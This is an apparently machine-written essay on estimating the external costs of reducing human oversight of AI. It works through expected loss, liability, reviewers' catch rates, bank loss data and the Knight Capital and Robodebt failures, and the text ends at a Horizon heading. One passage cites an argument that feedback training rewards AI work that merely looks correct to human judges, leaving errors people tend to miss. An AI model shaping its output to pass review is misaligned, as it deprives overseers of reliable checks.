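# Estimating the size of external costs from weakened human oversight of AI

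## Human oversight, external cost and expected loss

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of reviewing, correcting, stopping or taking over from an automated system. It takes time and adds to the wage bill. An organisation that cuts oversight keeps the savings, but customers, other firms and the public bear part of any harm that results. Economists call that part an external cost. Lawmakers considering liability rules, taxes or insurance requirements for AI would want a rough estimate of this cost, but no accepted overall figure exists. Most methods for estimating it come from older fields, chiefly accident law and transport economics.

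### What overseers do, and how to value it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring an AI system and intervening when something looks wrong. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting a process, escalating a decision or retraining the system. In one of their examples, a tool looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Radiologists or emergency doctors review its warnings and interpret the images before they decide on treatment, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for drift in the tool's performance. In *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), oversight also includes taking manual control when a system fails. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output and bring it to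 a safe halt, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

A check is a point where a person can catch an error before it does harm, such as a doctor's reading of a scan. An audit a week later comes too late to help that patient, though it may protect later ones.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Expected loss combines the two in one number, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an automated claims system has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1m loss and a 1% chance of causing a $50m loss. The expected loss is $0.1m plus $0.5m, or $0.6m a year. A reviewer who halves both probabilities is worth $0.3m a year before wages. A reviewer who cannot prevent the large failure but always limits the loss from it to $10m is worth more, $0.4m, because the expected loss from that failure falls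 from $0.5m to $0.1m. The expected loss is an average over many years or many similar firms, so the actual loss in any one year will differ from it.

### Who bears the loss

An external cost is the part of a harm that falls on parties other than the organisation whose choice made the harm more likely or larger. *Sustainable Transport Infrastructure Charging and Internalisation of Transport Externalities* (Schroten, van Essen and colleagues, 2019), a study for the European Commission, defines the same idea as social cost, meaning everything an activity costs society, minus the private cost that the person doing it bears. In its example, a driver's exhaust damages other people's health, and the driver does not consider that damage when deciding whether to drive.

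*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that places orders for a company. A mistaken order changes the vendor's books, a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash. If the goods matter for safety, it also changes workers' risk. None of these parties agreed to let the agent act. The book defines expected harm as the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and the propagation of the error, summed over every party the action reaches. Propagation is the difference between the agent and a clerk, since the agent may place forty orders before anyone checks.

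An estimate of the cost to society should not count every loss in that sum in full. If a mistaken order sends money to one vendor that would otherwise have gone to its rival, the rival's loss is largely the vendor's gain. An injured worker's loss should count in full because no one else has a corresponding gain.

### A firm that cuts its reviewers

Suppose a firm saves $2m a year by cutting the people who review its AI system's output. Its own expected loss rises by $1m, from refunds, rework and lost business, and other people's rises by $3m.

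| $m a year | Firm | Everyone else | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from fewer reviewers | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Rise in the firm's own expected loss | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rise in others' expected loss | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| **Balance without liability** | **+1** | **−3** | **−2** |
| Half of the outside loss returned to the firm | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| **Balance with liability** | **−0.5** | **−1.5** | **−2** |

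Without liability the firm gains $1m, society loses $2m, and the external cost is $3m. These are three different numbers, and it is easy to quote one where another belongs. (Counting the $2m as a gain to society assumes that the former reviewers find equally useful work elsewhere.)

If courts make the firm pay for half of the outside loss, cutting the reviewers turns from a $1m gain into a $0.5m loss, and a firm that calculates this keeps them. Liability can change the decision without covering the whole outside loss. The firm compares its $2m saving with its own $1m loss plus the share of the $3m outside loss it must pay, so it breaks even when that share is one third. The break-even share depends heavily on the size of the outside loss. If the true outside loss were $30m, the break-even share would be one thirtieth. If it were $0.3m, even full liability would not stop the cut, nor should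 it, because society would come out $0.7m ahead.

### The argument that some cost stays outside

The case for expecting an external cost has three premises:

1. Checks prevent some harm.
2. Some of that harm would have fallen on people outside the organisation.
3. Liability, contracts and reputation do not return all of it to the organisation.

If all three conditions hold, an organisation that removes a check increases other people's expected loss and does not pay for all of that increase. This shows only that the external cost is above zero.

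Regulators rely on the first premise, since the stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The premise can fail in a particular workplace, because overseers miss errors and, as Gaube and colleagues point out, sometimes introduce their own. The second premise is hard to dispute for any system that acts on the world. In finance, Cecchetti and Lumsdaine warn in *AI and Systemic Risk* that investors and intermediaries can create spillovers when they use AI. They propose "skin in the game" rules so that providers and users of AI bear an appropriate share of the risk.

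Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Two of them can leave the loss with the victim, because the injurer may be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call these the "judgment proof" problem and the "disappearing defendant" problem.

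A firm's inability to pay matters most when the outside loss is rare and large. Suppose that the $3m in the example comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $3bn disaster, and that the firm has $150m in assets. A court may award the full $3bn, but the firm can pay at most $150m, so its expected payment is $0.15m a year. That is 5% of the outside loss, far below the one-third threshold, so the firm cuts its reviewers even though it is formally liable for the full loss.

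The chance of escaping suit depends partly on records, because a victim has to connect the harm to somebody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this connection as a condition of any liability rule, since an actor can be made to bear an external cost only if someone can trace it to that actor. For an AI agent, tracing requires a record that links each decision to the action that followed. Contracts are no substitute, since they bind only the parties that signed them. Reputation has the same weakness as liability, because a firm loses no goodwill over harm that nobody connects to it.

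The main objection can draw on Polinsky and Shavell (2010), who conclude that product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm to their customers, is often unwarranted, especially where market forces and regulation are already fairly strong. Both are fairly strong for many widely sold products. Buyers abandon dangerous products and regulators intervene, so manufacturers have good reason to take care even without liability. The same reasoning would apply to a firm that sells an AI service. If removing human reviewers makes the service worse, customers will leave, so the firm itself will bear much of the supposed external cost through lost sales.

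They also find that getting a dollar to a victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. At that rate, if the firm in the example cut its reviewers anyway and paid out $1.5m, legal expenses would raise society's loss from $2m to more than $3.5m. Liability benefits society in the example only if it deters the firm from making the cut, in which case the extra claims never arise.

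This objection applies to customers, who can stop buying, but has little bearing on strangers. A worker hurt because another company's agent ordered the wrong safety equipment has no purchase to withhold and may never have heard of the firm that ran the agent. Even for customers, the argument works only if they or a regulator notice the decline in quality. The external cost is therefore smaller, perhaps very small, for familiar, well-regulated products whose users are also the people at risk, but the third premise still stands for harm to third parties.

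### A model of unverified deployment

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this argument into a formal model. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) They give every task two costs. One is the cost of having an AI agent do it, which falls as computing power grows. The other is the cost of having a person verify the result:

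cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time until an outcome is known, which ranges from milliseconds for a program that fails to compile to years for an investment. Long delays make verification expensive because whoever signs off stays responsible for the result the whole time. Experience lowers this cost as long as wages do not rise faster than skill.

A firm automates a task when the agent is cheaper than the human wage, and it verifies the result when verification costs less than the firm's budget for it. The trouble lies in tasks that pass the first test and fail the second, a region that Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone. Software that passes every functional test but hides a security flaw would be an example. They write the resulting externality as

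X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of agent work in use, s is the share that people can affordably verify, and τ (tau), between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agents follow human intent. With 1,000 units of agent work, 60% of it verifiable and τ at 0.9, X is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 units. If the verifiable share drops to 40%, X rises to 60.

The firm's response to X depends on the "priced liability wedge", the amount that each unit of X costs the firm itself through insurance requirements, legal enforcement, disclosure rules or damage to its reputation. The firm maximises revenue minus the sum of its verification spending, its computing costs and the wedge times X. It therefore adds to its verification budget until the last dollar saves one dollar of priced liability.

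Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of X costs society $100 and the wedge is $30. A review team costing $1,500 would reduce X from 60 to 40. This would save society $2,000, more than the team costs, but the firm would save only $600 and so would not hire it. The firm would hire the team only if the wedge exceeded $75. As the wedge approaches zero, verification budgets fall to the minimum feasible level, which Catalini and colleagues call the central market failure of an economy run on agents.

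The model also predicts that firms spend more on verification when they deploy more agents and less when the agents are better aligned. A firm may therefore employ fewer reviewers because its system has improved, so a shrinking review team is weak evidence that external costs have risen.

All of this gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate τ, the verifiable share or the wedge from data, and X is in units of agent work with no dollar value. Their equation for the growth of capital subtracts X from output one for one, but that is a modelling choice. The formula allows almost any answer, including zero if alignment is perfect or verification is complete. It also treats verified work as harmless, which assumes a strong form of the first premise, and it includes waste that falls on the deploying firm itself, so X is related to external cost but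 is not the same quantity.

### Total or marginal, gross or net

Two estimates of "the" external cost can differ because they answer different questions.

A total external cost covers everything an activity imposes on others over some period. Schroten and colleagues put it at €987 billion for transport in the 28 countries then in the EU in 2016, with congestion counted only for roads. To estimate accident costs, which made up 29% of the total, they multiplied the number of casualties by a cost per casualty (€3,274,000 for a death) and divided the result among types of vehicle. A total shows how large a problem is and whether the people causing it cover its cost. For most kinds of transport, taxes and charges cover only 15 to 25% of external and infrastructure costs. A comparable total for AI would need a count of the harms that occur because checks are missing, which is much harder to get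 than a count of road deaths.

Marginal external cost is the rise in others' expected loss when one more organisation removes a check. The $3m in the example is a marginal figure, since it measures only the effect of this firm's decision on everyone else. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a corrective tax should ideally equal the marginal external cost, which is often difficult to estimate.

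Marginal cost also depends on what others do. The UK Department for Transport's appraisal guidance, *TAG Unit A5.4 Marginal External Costs* (2025), defines the marginal cost of driving as the change from adding or removing one vehicle, and lists separate values by road type and congestion level. Taking a car off an empty road barely changes other drivers' journey times. Similarly, a firm that removes its reviewers may add little external cost if firms that still have reviewers can warn the rest about a shared fault.

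Suppose, for illustration, that the expected outside loss is $0.1m when one firm has dropped its reviewers and grows with the square of the number of firms that have done so. The loss is $8.1m with nine such firms and $10m with ten. The average is then $1m per firm, but the tenth firm adds $1.9m. If each firm were charged the average, the tenth would pay little more than half of the loss it adds.

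The other distinction is between gross harm, which counts only the losses, and net harm, which subtracts automation's benefits, including the savings and any gains to outsiders. Gross harm is the right figure for deciding how much compensation victims might need or how much insurance a firm should carry, but whether the firm should remove the check at all depends on net harm. In the reviewer example, the gross harm is $4m, of which $3m is external, and the net loss to society is $2m. If dropping the reviewers also speeds up decisions, and customers value the time saved at $2.5m a year, society as a whole gains $0.5m from the cut, even though the gross external harm is still $3m and the people who suffer it are no better off.

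## The loss that a human check prevents

The value of a reviewer depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer stops, and how much harm the rest do. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as a product of three terms:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure, such as a wrong output. P(H | F, A) is the propagation probability, the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when it happens. Better model training and testing lower P(F). A human check lowers P(H | F, A) because the model makes the same errors but fewer of them cause harm.

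Srivastava and Sah set the automation level, which runs from 0 to 1, equal to the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for a person to override it, and how slowly people notice a failure. One high score is therefore enough for the whole process to count as highly automated. For example, a bank whose staff can override every decision still scores high if they learn of errors a month later.

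### A reviewer's worth in dollars

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, 1% of them are wrong, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. Without a reviewer, the 1,000 errors cost $5m a year.

| Share of errors caught | Propagation probability | Loss a year | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | $5m | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | $4m | $1m |
| 60% | 0.4 | $2m | $3m |

If customers bear $3,000 of each $5,000 loss, removing the better reviewer adds $1.8m a year to the external cost and removing the worse one adds $0.6m, even if the two have the same job title and salary.

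The table assumes that every uncaught error does harm. Srivastava and Sah prove that under this assumption the propagation probability equals the chance that a wrong output takes effect. An organisation can influence that chance through override powers and how quickly staff can halt the system. If some uncaught errors are harmless, the propagation probability is lower than the share of errors that go uncaught.

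Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and an average harm of $50,000. They assume that 85% of failures go through when the process is highly automated and 15% when people review the larger loans. Review therefore reduces the expected loss from $1.275m a month to $225,000, for an oversight cost of $100,000. The 85% and 15% are illustrative, and Srivastava and Sah leave measuring real propagation probabilities to future work. The $50,000 consists of fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, so the example leaves out any losses to the applicants.

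The formula assumes that the level of automation does not change the failure rate. Srivastava and Sah accept that it could change the rate in either direction. The rate might fall if a firm tests a system harder because nobody will review its output, or rise if the system meets more unusual cases because it handles more decisions.

A single catch rate also gives every error the same weight. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 errors cost $1,000 each and the other ten cost about $400,000 each, which again makes roughly $5m. A reviewer who catches 600 small errors and none of the large ones has a 60% catch rate but prevents only $0.6m of loss. Experiments on catch rates usually count errors without weighting them by cost, so almost any attempt to convert their results into dollars has this problem.

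### How often people catch AI errors

A firm's records seldom contain a catch rate, because nobody records an error they didn't notice. Researchers instead plant errors or compare the AI's output with an answer they already know.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Errors are rare among the 100,000 decisions in the example, so such experts would flag 9,900 correct decisions but only 440 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Catching 440 errors saves $2.2m, so the check saves nothing overall if each false alarm costs more than about $220 to handle.

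Medical imaging gives lower catch rates. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, so they caught 30% of its misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46%. When it was right, every group was correct about 80% of the time. The inexperienced readers' catch rate was therefore close to that of the 20% reviewer in the example, and even the best group fell well short of 60%.

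The numbers from live work with AI agents are lower still, but harder to interpret. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a team of agents that ran X-ray experiments. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the team's specialised agents introduced. The agents caught many of one another's errors, so those the person didn't detect did not necessarily get through. The person was most useful for judging whether results made scientific sense, while the agents found problems in code and logs.

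Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An awkward correction form could therefore lower the catch rate even if the firm keeps all its reviewers. Wrong advice can also make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided.

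Some published rates of automation bias are much lower because they measure something else. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include all AI-supported assessments, even those where the AI was right, so the figure does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Training might explain the gap, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

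People can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion on each mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. This is good evidence for trusting radiologists when most of them object, but it doesn't show what share of AI errors they catch, because it leaves out the errors that most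 of them accepted.

Human work also goes out with many errors that a reviewer should have caught. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial of scientific peer review in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. An estimate of what a firm gives up when it automates should therefore not use perfect review as its baseline.

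Experiments may overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment saw wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, or 30%. A reviewer whose system is wrong 1% of the time gets far less practice at disagreeing with it.

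How many errors a reviewer catches also depends on the time available. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer of company figures that another AI had drafted. The reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts and all of them when it could look up nine. Those rates do not carry over to people, but a clerk with thirty seconds per case also has time for only one or two lookups. A firm that doubles each reviewer's caseload may therefore lose much of the benefit of review, even though its formal review structure is unchanged.

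### Checks that prevent little

The case for removing human checks starts from these numbers, because dropping reviewers who catch few errors adds little to the expected loss. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws on AI oversight require a person to be present without making sure that the person can do anything useful. Some reviewers are in what Htin calls "warm body" roles, with no real influence over the outcome. Others have an impossible task. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumour patterns that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify its findings by eye. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and create an illusion of control.

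AI agents make errors harder to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors may be ones that people tend to miss. That argument is about AI-generated research and is partly a forecast, and the mammogram readers who were tougher on AI than on colleagues are some evidence that it doesn't apply everywhere. Even so, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

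A check that catches nothing leaves the propagation probability where it was, and removing it has no external cost. A reviewer in the example who catches 5% of errors prevents $250,000 of loss a year, possibly less than the cost of employing a small team. Htin frames the legal question with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times its size. Applied to a reviewer, the formula compares wages with the harm that the reviewer would have prevented, including harm to outsiders. On that test a firm can drop an ineffective reviewer without being negligent. (A poor reviewer may still be worth keeping as someone who can run the service by hand if the system goes down.)

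Some reviewers do more harm than good. The 20% reviewer in the example stops 200 errors. If the same person also reverses 200 of the 99,000 correct decisions, about one in 500, and each reversal costs as much as an ordinary error, the check does not reduce the total loss. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 that suggests how much human judgement can reduce a good system's accuracy. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had a language model to help. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians were using the model as an aid, not reviewing its diagnoses, but they clearly missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

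Automated systems also catch human errors. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency examinations with 176 confirmed brain bleeds. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of these but missed the other eight. In the fetal ultrasound study, readers showed automation bias by following most of the AI's misses, but they still did far better with it than without it. Their score rose from 68.9% to 90.0% on a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

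A reviewer can be valuable even when an AI system makes fewer errors than people. Suppose that people deciding alone would get 3% of the 100,000 cases wrong, at a cost of $15m. Replacing them with an unreviewed system that gets 1% wrong reduces the loss to $5m, and adding a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors reduces it to $2m. Automation greatly reduces the loss with or without the reviewer, but removing the reviewer adds $3m to it. The reviewer is worth less when the system is more accurate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same reviewer prevents $0.3m of losses, and the prevalence effect would probably lower that figure.

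A human check is also worth less when another check catches some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms. If an AI reviewer caught 71% of the 1,000 errors in the example, it would leave 290. A person who caught 60% of those would prevent $0.87m of loss, compared with $3m if that person were the only check. The person would prevent more loss if the AI reviewer shared the blind spots of the system it was checking, because it would then leave more errors to catch.

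Catching an error also does no good unless someone fixes it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a US food-benefit programme in which AI flags 80% of detectable payment errors and staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors are fixed. Staff performance has a modest effect in the simulation. When ordinary review continues alongside the AI, raising the staff's success rate from 60% to 100% increases the number of jurisdictions that reach the programme's error target from 24 to 27. The inputs are assumptions, so the simulation tests how much the result depends on them and doesn't show how well real caseworkers perform.

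All this is a good reason to remove particular checks after someone has measured them, but a poor one for removing checks in general. Measured catch rates range from about 12% to nearly half, and in the example a reviewer who catches 44% of errors prevents $2.2m a year in losses, before subtracting the cost of false alarms. The AI's accuracy is a poor substitute for such measurements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

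### Operational losses at banks that invest in AI

Experiments count errors but seldom measure the money lost as a result. Large American banks, however, have to report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve. These are losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. McLemore and Mihov (2025) used these confidential reports for 36 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 2010 to 2018 in *AI and Operational Losses*. The data cover 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 each. They measured AI investment by the share of each company's employees with AI skills, which other researchers had worked out from résumés.

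A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's share of AI staff was associated with 24% higher quarterly operational losses relative to assets. For the median company, with $174bn in assets, that is about $12m in additional losses a quarter.

A bank with heavy losses might hire AI specialists to reduce them, or weak management might cause both the losses and the hiring. McLemore and Mihov address this with an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects losses only through its effect on AI investment. They looked at where each company's science and engineering staff had studied as of 2010. Companies with many graduates from universities that were already strong in AI research found it easier to recruit AI specialists later. If those old hiring ties have no other effect on losses, the extra AI investment they predict works somewhat like a natural experiment.

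The 24% comes from the ordinary regression. The main instrumental-variable estimate implies roughly 49% higher losses per standard deviation, and an ordinary regression that compares each company with itself over time implies about 16%. All three are statistically significant, but they vary widely, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The instrumental-variable estimate could still be biased if banks that recruit from leading research universities also run riskier or more complicated businesses, although the result holds after controlling for losses before 2010, regional labour markets and ties to universities strong in computer science.

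One standard deviation more AI investment was also associated with 22 to 30% more severe quarterly losses, meaning those in the top 10%, 5% or 1% by size relative to assets. The link between AI and losses was stronger at companies with weaker risk management, which fits the idea that internal controls limit the damage. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because the index of risk-management quality covers only 17 of the 36 companies and McLemore and Mihov had to carry its 2013 values forward to 2018. Losses rose about a year after a company increased its AI staff and the effect did not last, which looks more like trouble during installation than a permanent rise in risk.

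McLemore and Mihov mention reduced human oversight as one possible cause, but they measure AI-skilled staff and have no data on reviewers. A bank could hire many AI specialists and keep every check it had. The breakdown by type of loss also gives little support to the oversight explanation. The increase came from external fraud, problems with clients and products, and system failures. Losses from processing and transaction errors, where an uncaught automated mistake would most naturally appear, showed no statistically significant increase. That estimate was positive but imprecise, so missing checks may still have played some part, but the evidence falls well short of attributing the whole 24% increase to weaker oversight.

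The data also cover only the banks' own losses. Some of these began as harm to other people, since the client category, which made up about 70% of all losses, includes fines and settlements with customers. In those cases, the law has already made the bank pay for the harm. Harm to customers that never led to a payment is missing from the data, while money lost to fraud is partly a transfer to the fraudster. The $12m therefore cannot be used as an estimate of external cost, and it is unclear whether the true figure is higher or lower. The data end in 2018, before banks could use today's language models and agents.

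*Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms that invest more in AI have less volatile sales, earnings and cash flows. This is compatible with the bank results, because a bank can forecast its revenue better and still lose more to fraud. Steadier earnings also do not make a firm safer in every sense. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, by Babina and colleagues, finds that AI investment makes a firm's share price move more closely with the stock market. Each standard deviation increase in AI investment raises the firm's beta, the usual measure of this, by 0.05.

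AI may also help firms recover from shocks. Han, Shen and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm Resilience*, studied share prices around natural disasters. A goods-producing firm with AI skills in 2.4% of its job postings recovered roughly all the market value it would otherwise have lost. They found no similar benefit for service firms, or for any firms after cyberattacks or industrial accidents. Banks are service firms, and a system outage is more like a cyberattack than a natural disaster, so this study hardly contradicts McLemore and Mihov.

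*Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics* (Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues, 2025) finds that productivity growth was 6 to 10% more volatile at French firms that used predictive AI. The difference appeared only among firms that bought their AI from outside suppliers, and it was smaller where IT engineers and technicians did more of the work. Like the bank study, this suggests that the same technology does more damage where fewer people at the firm understand it. However, the study measures technical staff, so it is not direct evidence about people who check outputs.

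A direct test would compare similar decisions with and without a human check. Srivastava and Sah propose using rules that require human review above a set risk score or transaction value. If the threshold is $10,000, a $10,100 payment gets a review and a $9,900 payment does not, though the two are otherwise much alike. A difference in harm between payments just above and just below the threshold would therefore show what the review prevents. They estimate that a broader comparison across industries would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and a count of all the deployments the incidents came from.

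## What past failures with missing checks cost

McLemore and Mihov measured what banks lost but had no data on which checks were missing. The historical method works the other way round. It begins with one failure that investigators have already traced to a missing or ignored check, and turns its cost into a yearly figure in five steps:

1. Choose a failure in which an organisation had removed, skipped or overridden a check.
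2. Add up what the failure cost everyone.
3. Estimate the attributable share, which is the fraction of that cost that a working check would have prevented.
4. Keep only the part that fell on people outside the organisation.
5. Divide by the number of comparable systems that ran without the check, and by the years they ran.

As a formula:

external cost per system per year = total cost × attributable share × outside share ÷ (systems × years)

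Suppose a failure cost $500m, a check would have prevented half of that, and outsiders bore 60% of the preventable half. The missing check then cost outsiders $150m. If 50 similar systems ran without the check for ten years each and only this one failed, the average cost to outsiders was $0.3m per system per year. Counting only the system that failed would give $15m per year, which is the cost for a system certain to fail once in ten years.

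The Knight Capital, Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS failures have unusually good public records. All four involved conventional software, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking and trading firm, lost more than $460m in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the trouble began when a technician copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. Knight had also moved the counter the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 small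 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. Knight's system sent 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no automatic warning and did not display the firm's limits. Technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too and increased the loss. Knight had people who could take over but no instructions on when to disconnect the system.

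Knight's mistaken trades were in 154 stocks. In 37 of them, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones, but the SEC did not estimate either effect. One trader's loss is largely another's gain, so most of the $460m Knight lost was probably a transfer, and outsiders as a group may even have come out ahead. The gross external cost is the total lost by traders who got worse prices, which nobody seems to have calculated.

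Knight's owners bore the $460m loss, and the firm paid a further $12m to settle charges (SEC, 2013). The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, so a disorderly collapse could have hurt many other people. Under the historical method, this near miss counts as zero because only what happened is included. If, for illustration, there was a 10% chance of a collapse costing outsiders $5bn, the expected outside loss from that risk alone would be $500m, more than Knight itself lost.

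### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to Information Age, the system divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight. If the estimate did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

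Averaging annual income works only for people with steady earnings. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in all, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the student seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits. The expert for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote in The Conversation that the assumption of steady earnings is least likely to hold for students and people without standard full-time hours. The commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was both inaccurate and unlawful.

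Under Robodebt, no official had to establish what a person had earned in a given fortnight before the debt went out. People in charge overrode the checks that existed higher up. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law, and that the proposal later put to Cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals then ruled against averaging in numerous cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019.

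The cost of robodebt is hard to add up because the large published figures measure different things. Mortgage Business gives the total of unlawful debts, and The New Daily (2023) gives the amount the government actually took. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the compensation, and The New Daily (2026) gives the overall cost to the government.

| Robodebt figure | Amount | What it measures |
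|---|---|---|
| Unlawful debts | A$1.73bn | Demands on more than 400,000 people, including debts they never paid |
| Money wrongfully recovered | over A$750m | Payments by 381,000 people |
| Compensation in 2022 | about A$112m | Payments under the original settlement |
| Further compensation | A$475m | Amount that a court approved in June 2026 |
| Cost to the government | over A$2.4bn | The scheme's total cost after several class actions |

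Adding these rows would count the same money several times. Refunds return the money the government took, while compensation is for the harm caused by taking it. The two compensation payments come to about A$587m, so most of the A$2.4bn must be refunds, cancelled debts and other costs. For step 4, A$587m is probably the best starting point, and it is less than a quarter of the headline figure. It may not cover all the harm, because some people took out loans, ran up credit card debt or drew down their pension savings to pay debts they did not owe.

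### Horizon's false shortfalls
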